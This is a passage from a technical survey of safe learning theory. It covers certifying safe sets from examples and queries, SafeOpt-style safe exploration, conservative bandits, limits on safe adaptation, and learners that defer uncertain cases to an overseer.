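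One consequence is that the union of two learnable classes is also learnable, which helps a designer who can't decide between two assumptions about the safe set. The learner runs a scheme for each class and discards any closure that doesn't contain all the examples, since the true safe set can't belong to the corresponding class. It then certifies the intersection of the remaining closures. The number of queries is the sum of the two schemes' sizes.

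### The triangle that must pass

Learning a half-plane shows what queries can add. Suppose a machine is safe when temperature plus twice the pressure is at most 165. The learner knows that the limit is linear but not what it is, and proceeds as follows.

1. It draws safe examples and forms their convex hull, which is a polygon.
2. At each corner of the polygon, it extends the two edges that meet there into a wedge. It closes the wedge with a third line through another corner, chosen so that the resulting triangle contains the whole hull.
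3. It queries the triangle's three corners. One of them is an example, so the learner already knows that answer.
4. It certifies the first triangle whose corners are all safe.

A half-plane is convex, so if it contains three points, it contains the triangle between them. A triangle that passes the check therefore can't include a forbidden setting.

Suppose the hull is the rectangle with temperatures from 40 to 60 and pressures from 40 to 50. The table gives one possible triangle at each corner, with settings written as (temperature, pressure).

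| Corner of the hull | Other two corners of the triangle | Temperature + 2 × pressure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 40) | (70, 40) and (40, 70) | 150 and 180 | Fails |
| (60, 40) | (30, 40) and (60, 70) | 110 and 200 | Fails |
| (40, 50) | (40, 20) and (70, 50) | 80 and 170 | Fails |
| (60, 50) | (60, 20) and (30, 50) | 100 and 130 | Passes |

The learner certifies the last triangle. Its area is 450, compared with 200 for the hull, so the queries have more than doubled the certified region.

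At least one triangle always passes. If the boundary of the safe half-plane slides towards the hull without turning, it first touches the hull at some corner, here (60, 50), with the whole hull on the side away from the forbidden region. The two edges at that corner therefore run away from the forbidden region or along the line, so the wedge between them stays on the safe side however far it extends, and any triangle cut from it is safe. The learner doesn't know which corner this is, so it tries them all, which takes at most three queries per corner.

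Coverage is high because the output is always a triangle, and triangles have a small VC dimension, whereas a convex hull can have as many corners as there are examples. If all the safe cases that arise lie on a circle, the hull has zero coverage, but the certified triangle covers everything except the arcs beyond its three sides. Those arcs contain no examples, so the triangle misses at most three of the gaps between neighbouring examples.

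### More dimensions, and the Boolean cube

With d dials, the triangle is replaced by a *simplex*, its generalisation with d + 1 corners. A very large number of faces may now meet at a corner of the hull. The learner builds a simplex from each choice of d of these faces and looks for one whose corners are all safe. Hanneke and colleagues bound the number of simplexes by m^(d²+1) for m examples, which is 10^303 for ten dials and 1,000 examples.

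Querying every corner of every simplex is out of the question. The learner instead uses a randomized procedure by Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan that infers the labels of a large set of points from a few well-chosen queries. Their number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. Up to constant factors, the whole algorithm needs

(d² log d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε safe examples and d³ log³ d · log(1/(εδ)) queries.

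Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes somewhat more than ten times as many examples but adds only a fixed number of queries.

In the plane, the learner never misses a violation. In higher dimensions, the randomized procedure may mislabel a corner, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. The learner could restore certainty with only d + 1 more queries, by checking each corner of the simplex it has chosen and certifying only the hull of its examples if any corner is forbidden. A failure of the procedure would then reduce coverage without permitting a forbidden case.

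The same class becomes unlearnable when the cases are the corners of a cube. Consider again the commands with 20 yes-or-no attributes, and suppose a command is safe if a weighted sum of them reaches some threshold. For each of the 1,048,576 possible commands, some choice of weights and threshold forbids that command and permits all the others. So if every command is safe, the learner can't certify any command until it has seen that command or asked about it.

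In continuous space, the algorithm's advantage comes from querying points that may be far from the data. The cube has no intermediate points to query, because a command is either reversible or not. Even where intermediate points exist, the oracle must be able to judge cases that might never arise in use.

### One forbidden action in a million

Hanneke and colleagues use an even simpler class to separate Valiant's model from ordinary PAC learning. Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 possible actions, of which at most one is forbidden. The hypothesis class contains the full set of actions and every set that leaves out exactly one. Its VC dimension is 1, because any single action can be safe or forbidden, but no two can both be forbidden.

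An ordinary learner permits everything unless it sees the exception. If the exception makes up more than 1% of the cases that arise, 299 random labelled cases have at least a 95% chance of including it. If it makes up less, permitting it gives an error rate below 1%. So 299 cases are enough to learn this class to within 1% error.

Now suppose that all the actions are safe and arise equally often, and that the learner must be certain of every action it admits. The actions form a star, so the closure contains only those the learner has seen or tested, and 99% coverage requires 990,000 distinct actions. Random examples repeat, so collecting that many from them alone would take about 4.6 million draws.

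If there is an exception, the learner may finish early, because it can certify all the other actions once it finds the forbidden one. Testing in random order, it would make about 500,000 queries on average before finding the exception or reaching 990,000 actions.

Accepting a small chance of failure only slightly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the exception is equally likely to be any action. A learner that tests k actions without finding it may leave out 10,000 of the others but must admit the rest untested. It avoids a missed violation only if the exception is among the actions it tested or left out, which has probability (k + 10,000)/1,000,000. Reaching 95% takes 940,000 tests. Safe examples can replace some of the tests, but the learner still needs at least 940,000 examples and tests in total.

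The two learners treat untested actions differently. One permits them by default, which takes few queries and is wrong about at most one action in a million, though that one may be catastrophic. The other forbids them by default, which rules out this error but requires the learner to establish the safety of nearly every action separately. A small VC dimension means that the first learner can become accurate with few queries, but it does not guarantee that few will be enough for the second.

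Forbidding by default doesn't always require many examples. If at most one action in the million were safe, a single safe example would reveal the whole safe set. The number needed also depends on how often each action arises. If 1,000 actions accounted for 99% of use, checking them would give 99% coverage, and random examples would tend to find them. The figure of 990,000 applies when use is spread evenly.

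Queries help when the answer about one case gives information about many others. Hanneke and colleagues show this by modifying the class. Suppose exactly one action, number i, is forbidden, and add a second row of a million cases in which case x is safe exactly when x is at least i. A query about the middle of the second row shows which half of the first row contains the forbidden action, and 20 such queries find it. Learning the modified class from safe examples alone is still about as hard as learning the original.

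### Asking which of two cases is safer

A richer kind of question can also provide this shared information. Suppose each case has a score and is safe if the score is at least zero. A *comparison query* asks which of two cases has the higher score. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of film recommendations, where a membership query asks whether someone liked a film and a comparison query asks which of two films she preferred.

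For half-planes, the score rises with distance from the boundary on the safe side, so comparisons identify the safe example nearest the boundary. This is the corner that the triangle algorithm has to find by trial and error. Kane and colleagues use it to label a fixed collection of n points in the plane. In each round their learner:

- picks 30 unlabelled points at random and queries their labels;
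- uses at most 30 comparisons to find the safe point and the forbidden point nearest the boundary;
- forms the hull of the safe points and the hull of the forbidden ones, and extends the two edges at each nearest point into a wedge;
- labels everything in the first wedge safe and everything in the second forbidden.

Every label is correct, and each round has at least a 50% chance of labeling half of the remaining points. A million points therefore take about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 queries. A learner that can query only the labels of the given points may have to query nearly all of them.

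In the worst case, the saving disappears in three dimensions. Kane and colleagues arrange n points so that, for each point, some half-space forbids only that point, and all these half-spaces rank the points in the same order. The comparisons then reveal nothing, and the learner must again search for a hidden exception. Comparisons don't help with the million actions either. If at most one action is forbidden, the winner of a comparison must be safe, but the loser may still be forbidden, so each comparison clears at most one action.

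Limited precision rules out the arrangements of cases that require many queries. For weighted-sum rules on N yes-or-no attributes, the number of queries needed to label all 2^N cases grows at most as N² log² N if the oracle answers both membership queries and comparison queries, which ask it to rank cases. With membership queries alone, the number grows exponentially with N. For 100 attributes, N² log² N is about 440,000, while 2^100 is about 10^30.

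The number of queries needed depends on the *inference dimension*, the smallest k such that, in any set of k cases, at least one case's label can be inferred from the answers to all the permitted questions about the others. For half-planes with comparisons, k is 5. When k is finite, labelling n cases takes on the order of k log k · log n queries. When it is infinite, a learner with error ε needs on the order of 1/ε queries in the worst case.

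Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, avoid the worst case by assuming a distribution in which few cases lie very far out and few lie close to any one hyperplane. Their learner is reliable in Rivest and Sloan's sense. With comparisons, it needs about d log²(1/ε) queries in d dimensions, ignoring smaller factors. Because it labels only the cases that the answers determine, a wrong assumption about the distribution can make it use more queries or label fewer cases, but cannot make it miss a violation.

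Hopkins and colleagues prove that, with membership queries alone, the number of queries needed for the same task grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) when the cases are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. In eleven dimensions the exponent is 5, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies this lower bound by about 100,000.

This lower bound is consistent with the simplex algorithm, whose query count grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, because the bound allows queries only inside the ball. Suppose the cases fill a disc and all are safe. A learner confined to the disc can certify only the polygon spanned by its queries, and it needs 26 queries to cover 99% of the disc and 257 to cover 99.99%. A learner that may also query points outside the disc can enclose it in a triangle and, if the three corners are safe, certify the whole disc.

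A comparison oracle needs a consistent scale of safety. An expert may know that two doses are both safe without knowing which is closer to the limit, and a regulator's yes-or-no rule may not define a scale. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that answers may be unreliable when two scores are almost equal, but they assume in their theorems that every answer is right. They also mention 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum, which suggested that queries about arbitrary points can work badly in practice. One possible reason is that a point far from the real data may mean nothing to the person judging it. The triangle algorithm carries the same risk because it queries distant corners.

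### Asking about a whole set

Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) described several kinds of question a learner can ask. In a *subset query*, the learner proposes a set and asks whether every case in it belongs to the target. The oracle answers "yes" or gives a counterexample, a case in the proposed set that doesn't belong to the target. A learner of safe sets can use this query to check whether a proposed certified set contains any missed violations.

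One subset query solves the million-action problem. The learner proposes all the actions, and the oracle either approves them or names the forbidden one. If the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no", the learner repeatedly halves the set of actions that might be forbidden. After the first "no", seven more questions reduce this set to at most 7,813 actions, and certifying all the others gives more than 99% coverage. Finding the forbidden action takes at most 21 questions in total.

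In an *equivalence query*, another of Angluin's types, the learner asks whether its proposed set is exactly the target. If it isn't, the counterexample may be an element wrongly included or one wrongly left out. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) describes a target that contains one unknown element. A learner that may propose only one-element sets can need as many guesses as there are elements. If it may also propose the empty set, one query is enough, because the only possible counterexample is the target's element.

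The case of the million actions mirrors this example. Suppose action 8 is forbidden and the learner proposes every action except 5. The oracle may answer an equivalence query with 5, a false alarm because 5 is safe, and it can do the same with nearly all the other actions in later queries. A subset query with the same proposal forces the oracle to name 8, because false alarms don't count as counterexamples. Subset queries are therefore more useful for one-sided learning.

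A subset query requires far more work from the oracle. To answer "yes", the oracle must know that every case in the set is safe, which a person can't establish by inspecting cases one at a time. A program verifier can sometimes do so by proving that a property holds for all inputs, and a failed proof may yield a counterexample. Checking 300 random members and finding no violation doesn't justify a "yes", because it only supports a violation rate below 1%.

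For some classes, the learner can do this work itself. Checking whether a triangle lies inside a half-plane is a subset query, but half-planes are convex, so three membership queries, one for each corner, are enough. No such reduction exists for the million actions, because knowing that 999,999 of them are safe doesn't show whether the last one is.

The table compares the costs when all the actions are safe or, for subset queries, in the worst case.

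| Question | What the oracle must be able to do | Queries for 99% coverage of the million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Judge any single case | 990,000 |
| Comparison | Rank any two cases on one scale of safety | 990,000 |
| Subset, "yes" or "no" only | Judge all the cases in a set together | 8 |
| Subset, with a counterexample | Also name a violation if there is one | 1 |

### Computing time and open problems

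All these figures are counts of questions and leave out the computation needed to choose them. The simplex algorithm needs a moderate number of questions, but it first has to list the candidates, and there may be 10^303 of them. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can learn half-spaces in Valiant's model. Their characterisation doesn't guarantee fast learning for other classes either, because the proof shows that a short scheme exists without giving a quick way to find it.

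The method also covers machines with several linear limits, but the bound on the number of queries is again enormous. With two dials, two limits and 1,000 examples, it exceeds 10^30.

Comparison queries don't always make the computation manageable. With N attributes, a straightforward version of Kane and colleagues' method checks each of the 2^N cases to see whether the answers so far determine its label. They leave open whether a learner could run in time polynomial in N. Hopkins and colleagues' algorithm does run in polynomial time, given their assumptions about the distribution.

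For half-spaces, the smallest sufficient number of queries is also unknown. The general lower bound is about d/9 examples or queries, while the algorithm's query count grows slightly faster than d³. On finite domains, the characterisation determines the number of examples or queries needed only up to polynomial factors, so it may not distinguish a class that needs 100 from one that needs 10,000.

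Hanneke and colleagues have no exact condition for learnability on infinite domains. A finite VC dimension is necessary but not sufficient, since the class with a single hidden exception among the whole numbers is unlearnable. A finite one-centred star number is sufficient but not necessary, as an infinite version of the class with the second row shows. The counting argument for coverage fails because there are infinitely many cases to ask about. Hanneke and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 2 in which the closures that a single query can produce have infinite VC dimension.

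## Theorems on learning when a query is itself an action

Five of the ten queries in the dose example concerned forbidden doses. If the only way to ask about a dose is to give it to a patient, the learner may query only doses it has already certified. Every hypothesis in the version space already classifies those doses as safe, so a yes-or-no answer cannot rule out any hypothesis. A learner that starts with only dose 0 certified can therefore never certify a higher dose.

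The learner therefore needs richer answers. Suppose each action returns a number, the *safety margin*, which measures how far the action was from being forbidden. An action is safe if its margin is at least zero. For a drug, the margin could be the distance between a patient's blood reading and the toxic level. A large margin at one dose is evidence that slightly higher doses are safe too.

### Growing the certified set from a safe start

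Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system while keeping every setting it tries above a safety threshold. They applied it to film recommendation and to therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, follow the same steps with a simpler way of estimating the margin. Their learner needs three things:

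- a *safe seed*, meaning at least one setting that it knows to be safe before it starts;
- a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the margin can change when the setting changes by one unit;
- a confidence interval for the margin at each setting, calculated from noisy measurements so that all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The seed can perform badly. For example, if a robot arm has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, the seed can be a controller that barely moves the arm.

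Write l(x) for the lower end of the interval at setting x. A new setting x′ joins the certified set if some certified x satisfies

l(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0.

Even if the margin at x has the lowest value consistent with the data and falls at the maximum rate L between x and x′, it is still at least zero at x′.

The learner next measures whichever certified setting has the widest interval among those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the certified set. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones for the same setting, so the certified set never shrinks.

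SafeOpt estimates the margin with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values at every setting. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modifies the algorithm to remove the need to specify L. Baumann and colleagues point out that, without L, SafeOpt's guarantee still needs a known upper bound on another measure of the function's roughness, which they consider less intuitive.

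### Halving the distance to the boundary

Suppose settings run upwards from 0 and the margin at x is 2 − x/2, so settings up to 4 are safe. The learner knows that 0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most 1 per unit, but not the formula. Assume for now that its measurements are exact.

At 0 the learner measures a margin of 2. The margin can't reach zero within 2 units, so the learner certifies everything up to 2. At 2 it measures 1 and certifies up to 3. At 3 it measures 0.5 and certifies up to 3.5. Each measurement halves the remaining distance to the boundary at 4, and after ten the certified set ends about 0.004 short of it.

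Bisection also halved the gap with each query, but it approached the boundary from both sides. SafeOpt's learner approaches only from the safe side, and its speed depends on how close L is to the true slope, which is 1/2 here. If the learner knew the true slope, its first measurement would certify everything up to 4. If it knew only that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit, each measurement would remove a quarter of the remaining distance, and after ten, about 0.23 would remain. If L is below the true slope, the learner can certify forbidden settings. With L = 0.4, the first measurement would certify everything up to 5, which is past the boundary at 4.

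Noise prevents the learner from getting arbitrarily close. If it can estimate margins only to within 0.1, it can't rely on margins smaller than about 0.2, and the guaranteed part of the certified set ends near 3.6.

### What the theorem guarantees, and how many measurements it takes

Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm tries only safe settings, stops after finitely many measurements, and returns a setting whose reward is within 2b of the best in the *reachable set*. Here b is the precision the user chose for the estimates, and the reachable set contains every setting that a learner could certify step by step from the seed if it knew the margins to within b. Sui and colleagues likewise prove that SafeOpt converges to the best setting reachable under the safety constraint, which may not be the best safe setting.

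The number of measurements depends mainly on the noise and the chosen precision. In the margin example, the grid has 121 settings from 0 to 6, the noise level is 0.1, and δ = 5%. If the estimator averages measurements within 0.05 of each setting, Baumann and colleagues' formula shows that 166 measurements in that neighbourhood are enough to bring the error at a setting below 0.1. Half of that error is allowed because the margin may vary by 0.05 within the neighbourhood, and the other half is allowed for noise. Halving the allowance for noise would require about four times as many measurements. The grid size and δ affect the number of measurements only through a logarithm.

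Once a setting's interval is narrow enough, the algorithm never needs to measure it again for precision, so the run takes at most about 121 × 166, or 20,000, measurements. The number is usually much smaller because neighbouring settings share data. But a grid with 121 values for each of five parameters has about 26 billion points, so this bound soon becomes useless as parameters are added. Bounds based on Gaussian processes replace the grid size with the amount of information that measurements can provide about the unknown function. This amount grows slowly if the function is smooth.

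### Safe regions that the learner never reaches

Now suppose the margin falls below zero at 4 but rises again, so that every setting from 6 upwards is also safe. The learner never reaches this second region. From a setting x it can certify only the points within margin/L of x, and all of those are safe, so the interval it certifies around an x below 4 can't extend across the forbidden gap. The same holds with more than one dial, where the interval becomes a ball.

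More measurements don't help, because the learner can take them only on its own side of the gap. If the best setting is 7, the algorithm converges on the best setting below 4. Its guarantee still holds, even though coverage can be very low. If nine tenths of the safe cases that arise lie beyond the gap, coverage can't exceed 10%.

*GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to search for the best safe policy overall, and Baumann and colleagues list it among several extensions for separate safe regions. Any such method needs something the basic learner lacks, such as a safe seed in a second region or a reliable way to abort a trial before it does harm.

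### Regret in linear bandits

A learner that must act safely from the first round may also earn less while it learns. Theorists study this loss with *bandit* problems, in which the learner picks one action per round and observes a noisy reward for only that action. *Regret* is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the best safe action. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the learner doesn't know the weights.

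Without a safety constraint, the usual method is optimism. The learner acts as if the most favourable weights that fit the data were true, and revises them if the reward is lower than they predicted. A learner that must satisfy a constraint involving the same unknown weights can't be optimistic about safety. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) addresses this with Safe-LUCB, an algorithm that first explores actions it knows to be safe, then pursues reward while still satisfying the constraint.

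*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) reports that the learner's regret bound depends on where the best action lies in the safe set. If the best action is on the boundary, the learner can approach it only as its estimates improve, and each round it plays cautiously adds to the regret. The paper also describes an algorithm whose regret in this setting grows at most in proportion to √T log T over T rounds.

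*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) obtains the same rate for a learner whose expected reward must stay above a threshold in every round. The learner starts with one action known to be safe and mixes it with exploratory ones. Suppose the safe action earns 1, the threshold is 0.8, and an untested action might earn as little as −1. Because rewards are linear, a mixture containing 10% of the untested action earns at least 0.8 in expectation. The learner can repeat this mixture until it has enough data to increase the untested action's share. If the safe action earned only 0.8, the learner could not safely include any of the untested action.

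These bounds mean that the average loss per round tends to zero, much as it does in linear bandits without a safety constraint. Because they are upper bounds, they limit how much extra loss strict safety can cause but don't prove that it causes any.

### Staying close to a baseline

A system that replaces an existing one often has to meet a weaker requirement, that it perform almost as well as its predecessor in total. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) study this requirement for a learner that shows a user two items in each round and observes only which one she prefers. An item's score is the probability that it would beat the best item available. At every point in the run, the total score so far of the better item in each pair must be at least 1 − α times what the trusted baseline would have scored.

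Such a learner can build up a surplus over what the constraint requires. If α is 5%, each round that shows the baseline adds 5% of the baseline's score to the surplus, so 19 such rounds offset one in which both items are worthless. When the surplus runs low, the learner falls back on the baseline. Comparing the baseline with itself would reveal nothing, so Deb and colleagues pair it with whichever promising item would be most informative. The constraint counts only the better item of the pair, so adding this item can't violate it.

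With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm meets the constraint throughout, and its regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + Δd²/(κ²α²s²),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of features, κ reflects how informative comparisons are at worst, Δ limits how far the baseline can fall short of the best item, and s is the baseline's lowest possible score. The first term has the same dependence on d and T as the bound for the unconstrained algorithm. The second is the cost of caution, and it doesn't contain T. It exists because the learner falls back only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Halving α makes this term four times as large.

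In simulations of 10,000 rounds with α = 5%, the unconstrained learner's average total fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner never fell below 99%, but it had 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's regret. Always choosing the baseline resulted in 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. Deb and colleagues tuned the confidence widths in these runs beyond what their theorem covers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety they observed.

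The loss in performance is small because the constraint permits so much. A user may see a terrible item beside the baseline, or occasionally two terrible items, and neither counts as a violation if the total is high enough. This would be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. A stricter version, in which every pair must meet the baseline's standard, remains open, as do lower bounds on how much performance a conservative learner must lose.

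### When the evidence comes too late

Saligrama (2026) proves in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* that strict safety can make good performance impossible, not just slow to achieve, a possibility the results so far leave open. His theorem concerns a controller whose probability of violating safety over T rounds must be at most η under every initially plausible model. Its regret is the difference between its expected reward and that of an informed controller, which knows the true model and must be safe only under that one.

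His example is a device that heats up. In each round the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u. The device starts with some thermal headroom, and each command uses up θu² of it, where θ is 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one. A healthy device can therefore run at full power indefinitely. The controller violates the constraint if the headroom falls below zero. It can't see the headroom, but after each command it observes θu plus noise. The initial headroom is 8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

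A controller that doesn't know which device it has must keep the sum of its squared commands at or below 8, in case the device is worn. Saligrama uses *commitment* to mean the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under the alternative model. Here, this is the first command that takes the sum above 8. The observation that follows this command comes too late to justify it.

*Precommitment information* is the most evidence that any safe controller can gather before it commits. Saligrama measures it in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the records that the two models would produce up to that point. Typically, n nats multiply the odds in favour of the true model by about eⁿ. A command u uses u² of a worn device's headroom and supplies u²/2 nats, so each unit of headroom yields half a nat however the controller uses it. Eight units yield 4 nats, which multiply the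 odds by about 55, and a longer run doesn't provide any more evidence.

### From missing evidence to lost reward

The proof links safety, evidence and reward in three steps.

1. On a worn device, commitment causes a violation. A safe controller can therefore commit with probability at most η if the device is worn.
2. The decision to commit depends only on the record so far. If 4 nats separate the two kinds of record, a controller that almost never commits on a worn device must often fail to commit on a healthy one.
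3. Each time it fails to commit on a healthy device, it loses the reward that it could have earned only by committing.

Write I for the precommitment information, and G for the gap between the informed controller's reward and the most that anyone can earn without committing. A simplified form of the theorem is then

regret ≥ G · (½e^(−I) − η) − (a small correction for runs that violate the constraint).

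Saligrama sets η = 1/T², so longer runs have to be safer. The bracket is positive when I is below 2 ln T − ln 2, which is about 13.1 nats for 1,000 rounds and 17.7 for 10,000. The device supplies only 4 nats, so the bracket is positive in both cases. G is nearly equal to T, because a controller that never commits earns at most √(8T), while the informed one earns T. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

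The simplified form understates the loss. When I = 4 nats, ½e^(−I) is about 0.009, so this form guarantees a loss of only about 0.9% of the gap. The exact form uses the smallest probability of not committing consistent with the available evidence, and gives much larger losses.

| Rounds | Informed controller earns | Most anyone earns without committing | Nats at which the simplified bound reaches zero | Nats available | Proven loss on a healthy device (exact form) |
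|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | 13.1 | 4 | about 600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 283 | 17.7 | 4 | about 7,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,828 | 26.9 | 4 | about 837,000 |

This is over-restriction because the healthy device could run at full power in every round, but no controller that meets the safety requirement can make much use of it.

The result depends heavily on how small η is. Suppose the controller uses all 8 units of headroom on a test and then commits if the readings look healthy enough. If it may wrongly commit on 5% of worn devices, it can recognise about 88% of healthy ones. If it may wrongly commit on only one in a hundred million, as the theorem requires for 10,000 rounds, the same test recognises fewer than 0.3%. The theorem also does not cover rules that limit total violations instead of the probability of any violation. Saligrama cites work on safe linear bandits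 in which such a rule allows the exploration near the boundary that strict safety forbids, making near-optimal learning possible.

The device is artificial, but Saligrama proves the same linear loss for a standard type of control problem. The controller has two inputs for keeping a system near its target. One draws on a hidden reserve, but the controller doesn't know which. Although it observes the system's state exactly, it can't gather enough evidence to make full use of the other input, because testing an input might exhaust the reserve.

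Limited evidence can still support partial adaptation. In another of his examples, one of eight components has a fault, and the controller has a fixed number of rounds to inspect them before it must protect every component it hasn't ruled out. Each extra protected component reduces output. With 36 inspections and an allowed failure probability of one in a million, an average of 3.6 components remain under suspicion. Over a run of 1,000 rounds, inspections included, the controller averages 39% of the maximum output, compared with about 16% for one that protects all eight components.

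### Conditions for recovery

Saligrama also proves a positive result. A controller can approach the informed controller's performance under these conditions:

- the unknown parameter is a single fixed number, and lower assumed values are always more cautious;
- a cautious experiment is safe and returns the system to a state from which the controller can safely run the next one;
- the experiments are informative, starting with the first;
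- a small error in the parameter costs only a small amount of reward, and rewards are bounded.

If each experiment adds at least a fixed amount of information and the loss is proportional to the error, regret grows no faster than √(T log T).

His example is a vehicle that drives towards a wall and brakes as hard as it can. The controller chooses the speed at which the vehicle enters the braking zone, but the strength of the brakes is unknown. Each stop is safe if the speed is low enough for the weakest plausible brakes, and each stop gives a new measurement of their strength. The vehicle then returns to the start, and the controller raises the entry speed as the lower end of the confidence interval for braking strength rises.

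The controller has to use the lower end of the estimated range, not the best estimate. An average of past measurements is too high half the time, and whenever it is too high, the vehicle hits the wall. More measurements make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. By the eleventh run, a controller that uses the average has crashed at least once with probability 82%.

In the same example, the controller must subtract about 1.6 standard errors from its estimate to keep the chance of a crash in a given run at 5%, and about 4.8 to keep it at one in a million. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the stricter controller needs about eight times as many runs to shrink its safety allowance to the same size.

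Small changes to the thermal device can also remove the obstacle. Suppose it recovers 0.02 units of headroom per round, so that the available evidence grows with time. In a run of 10,000 rounds, Saligrama's rule requires 18.4 nats of evidence before committing, and the controller could gather that much in about 1,440 rounds. Or suppose a sensor reads the headroom itself, with unit noise. The controller can then use up one unit and wait for about 37 readings, which would be enough because each one helps to show whether that unit has gone.

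### Does better knowledge remove the obstacle?

One could reply that engineers rarely face such a hopeless device, since they usually know more at the start or can repeat safe experiments. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) best supports this reply. Its agent learns, in a single run with no resets, how an unknown system such as a drone or a racing car responds to its controls.

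The agent keeps a set of models that fit the data. It follows only plans that would satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe region under every model in the set. Among those plans, it picks one that would visit an informative state under at least one of the models. The agent then learns either from reaching that state or from seeing the system depart from that model's prediction.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays safe throughout and finishes exploring within a bounded number of planning rounds, with a policy close to the best it could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The bound on rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the required precision, and noise limits how fine that precision can be. Prajapat and colleagues don't claim to find safe policies that are disconnected from those the agent starts with, because that could require executing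 unsafe ones, so this limitation of SafeOpt remains.

Prajapat and colleagues' theorems are compatible with Saligrama's because Prajapat and colleagues assume that the agent starts in a safe region where it can stay indefinitely and move between any two states within a limited time. Saligrama's thermal device can't satisfy this condition if headroom counts as part of its state, since lost headroom never returns. Prajapat and colleagues also assume known limits on the smoothness of the dynamics and, for their result on reward, a model that is already accurate inside the safe region.

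So the reply is correct for systems that can return to where they started and learn something on each trip. Saligrama makes the same point about earlier work on adaptive control, which assumes that safe operation stays informative. That assumption settles whether learning is possible and leaves only the question of how fast it is. Prior knowledge can help in the other cases too. If an inspection has shown that the device isn't worn, the controller can use full power immediately. But the controller can't get that knowledge from its own safe actions.

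Many systems fall between the two theorems. Plentiful precommitment information doesn't guarantee recovery, because the informative experiments for different alternatives may conflict, or the controller may have no safe route to the better regime. Saligrama's positive result covers only one unknown number, and he leaves open what happens when information keeps growing but more slowly than time. If a system wears out, overheats or uses up a reserve, then before relying on it to learn its own limits, a designer would have to calculate how much evidence safe operation can provide. If that is too little, a better learning algorithm won't help, and the missing evidence has to come from a new sensor, a separate test or an overseer who can answer without the action being taken.

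## Theorems on learners that can hand a decision to an overseer

A learner that can consult an overseer can act, refuse, or hand over the decision. When it can't tell whether a case is safe, it outputs "I don't know" and the overseer decides, so nobody has to try a dangerous action to find out. A learner that hands over every case never misses a violation, but the more over-restrictive a learner is, the more of the overseer's time it uses.

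The learner usually can't choose what it asks about. It has to handle cases one at a time, as they arrive.

### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK, a framework for such learners. In each round the environment presents a case, and the learner either predicts its label or says "I don't know". One wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner sees the correct label only after saying "I don't know", and the number of times it says so must stay below a fixed bound. Rivest and Sloan's learner can also say "I don't know", but its cases are drawn at random. In KWIK an adversary may choose the cases, so the bound must hold for every possible order.

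Li and colleagues' *enumeration algorithm* applies the conservative rule to both kinds of label. Whenever it outputs "I don't know", the surviving hypotheses disagree, so the correct label eliminates at least one of them. With 1,024 hypotheses, it therefore outputs "I don't know" at most 1,023 times. It makes no errors if the overseer always answers correctly and the hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis.

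Suppose doses are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 and the highest safe dose is one of them. If patients arrive needing doses of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner may have to ask about all 1,023 doses. Only one surviving hypothesis forbids each new dose, the one that puts the limit just below it, so a "safe" answer rules out only that hypothesis. Bisection would find the limit in ten queries, but the learner can't choose which patient comes next. If all 1,023 doses were safe and the patients arrived in random order, the learner would ask only about doses higher than every earlier one, about 7.5 questions on average.

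A learner that is allowed to make mistakes doesn't need to ask any questions. It predicts the label that most of the remaining hypotheses give. When that label is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses are ruled out, so a learner that starts with 1,024 hypotheses makes at most ten mistakes.

### Trading questions for mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners between these two extremes. The learner sees the correct label after every round. It may make at most k mistakes and tries to say "I don't know" as rarely as possible.

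With 1,024 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses support each label. If the smaller group has at least 32 members, the learner outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct label, which eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 32 times. Otherwise, it predicts the majority label. If that prediction is wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and the learner switches to the enumeration algorithm, which outputs "I don't know" at most 30 more times. The total stays below 64, and adjusting the cut-off as the set of surviving hypotheses shrinks lowers this bound to about 45.

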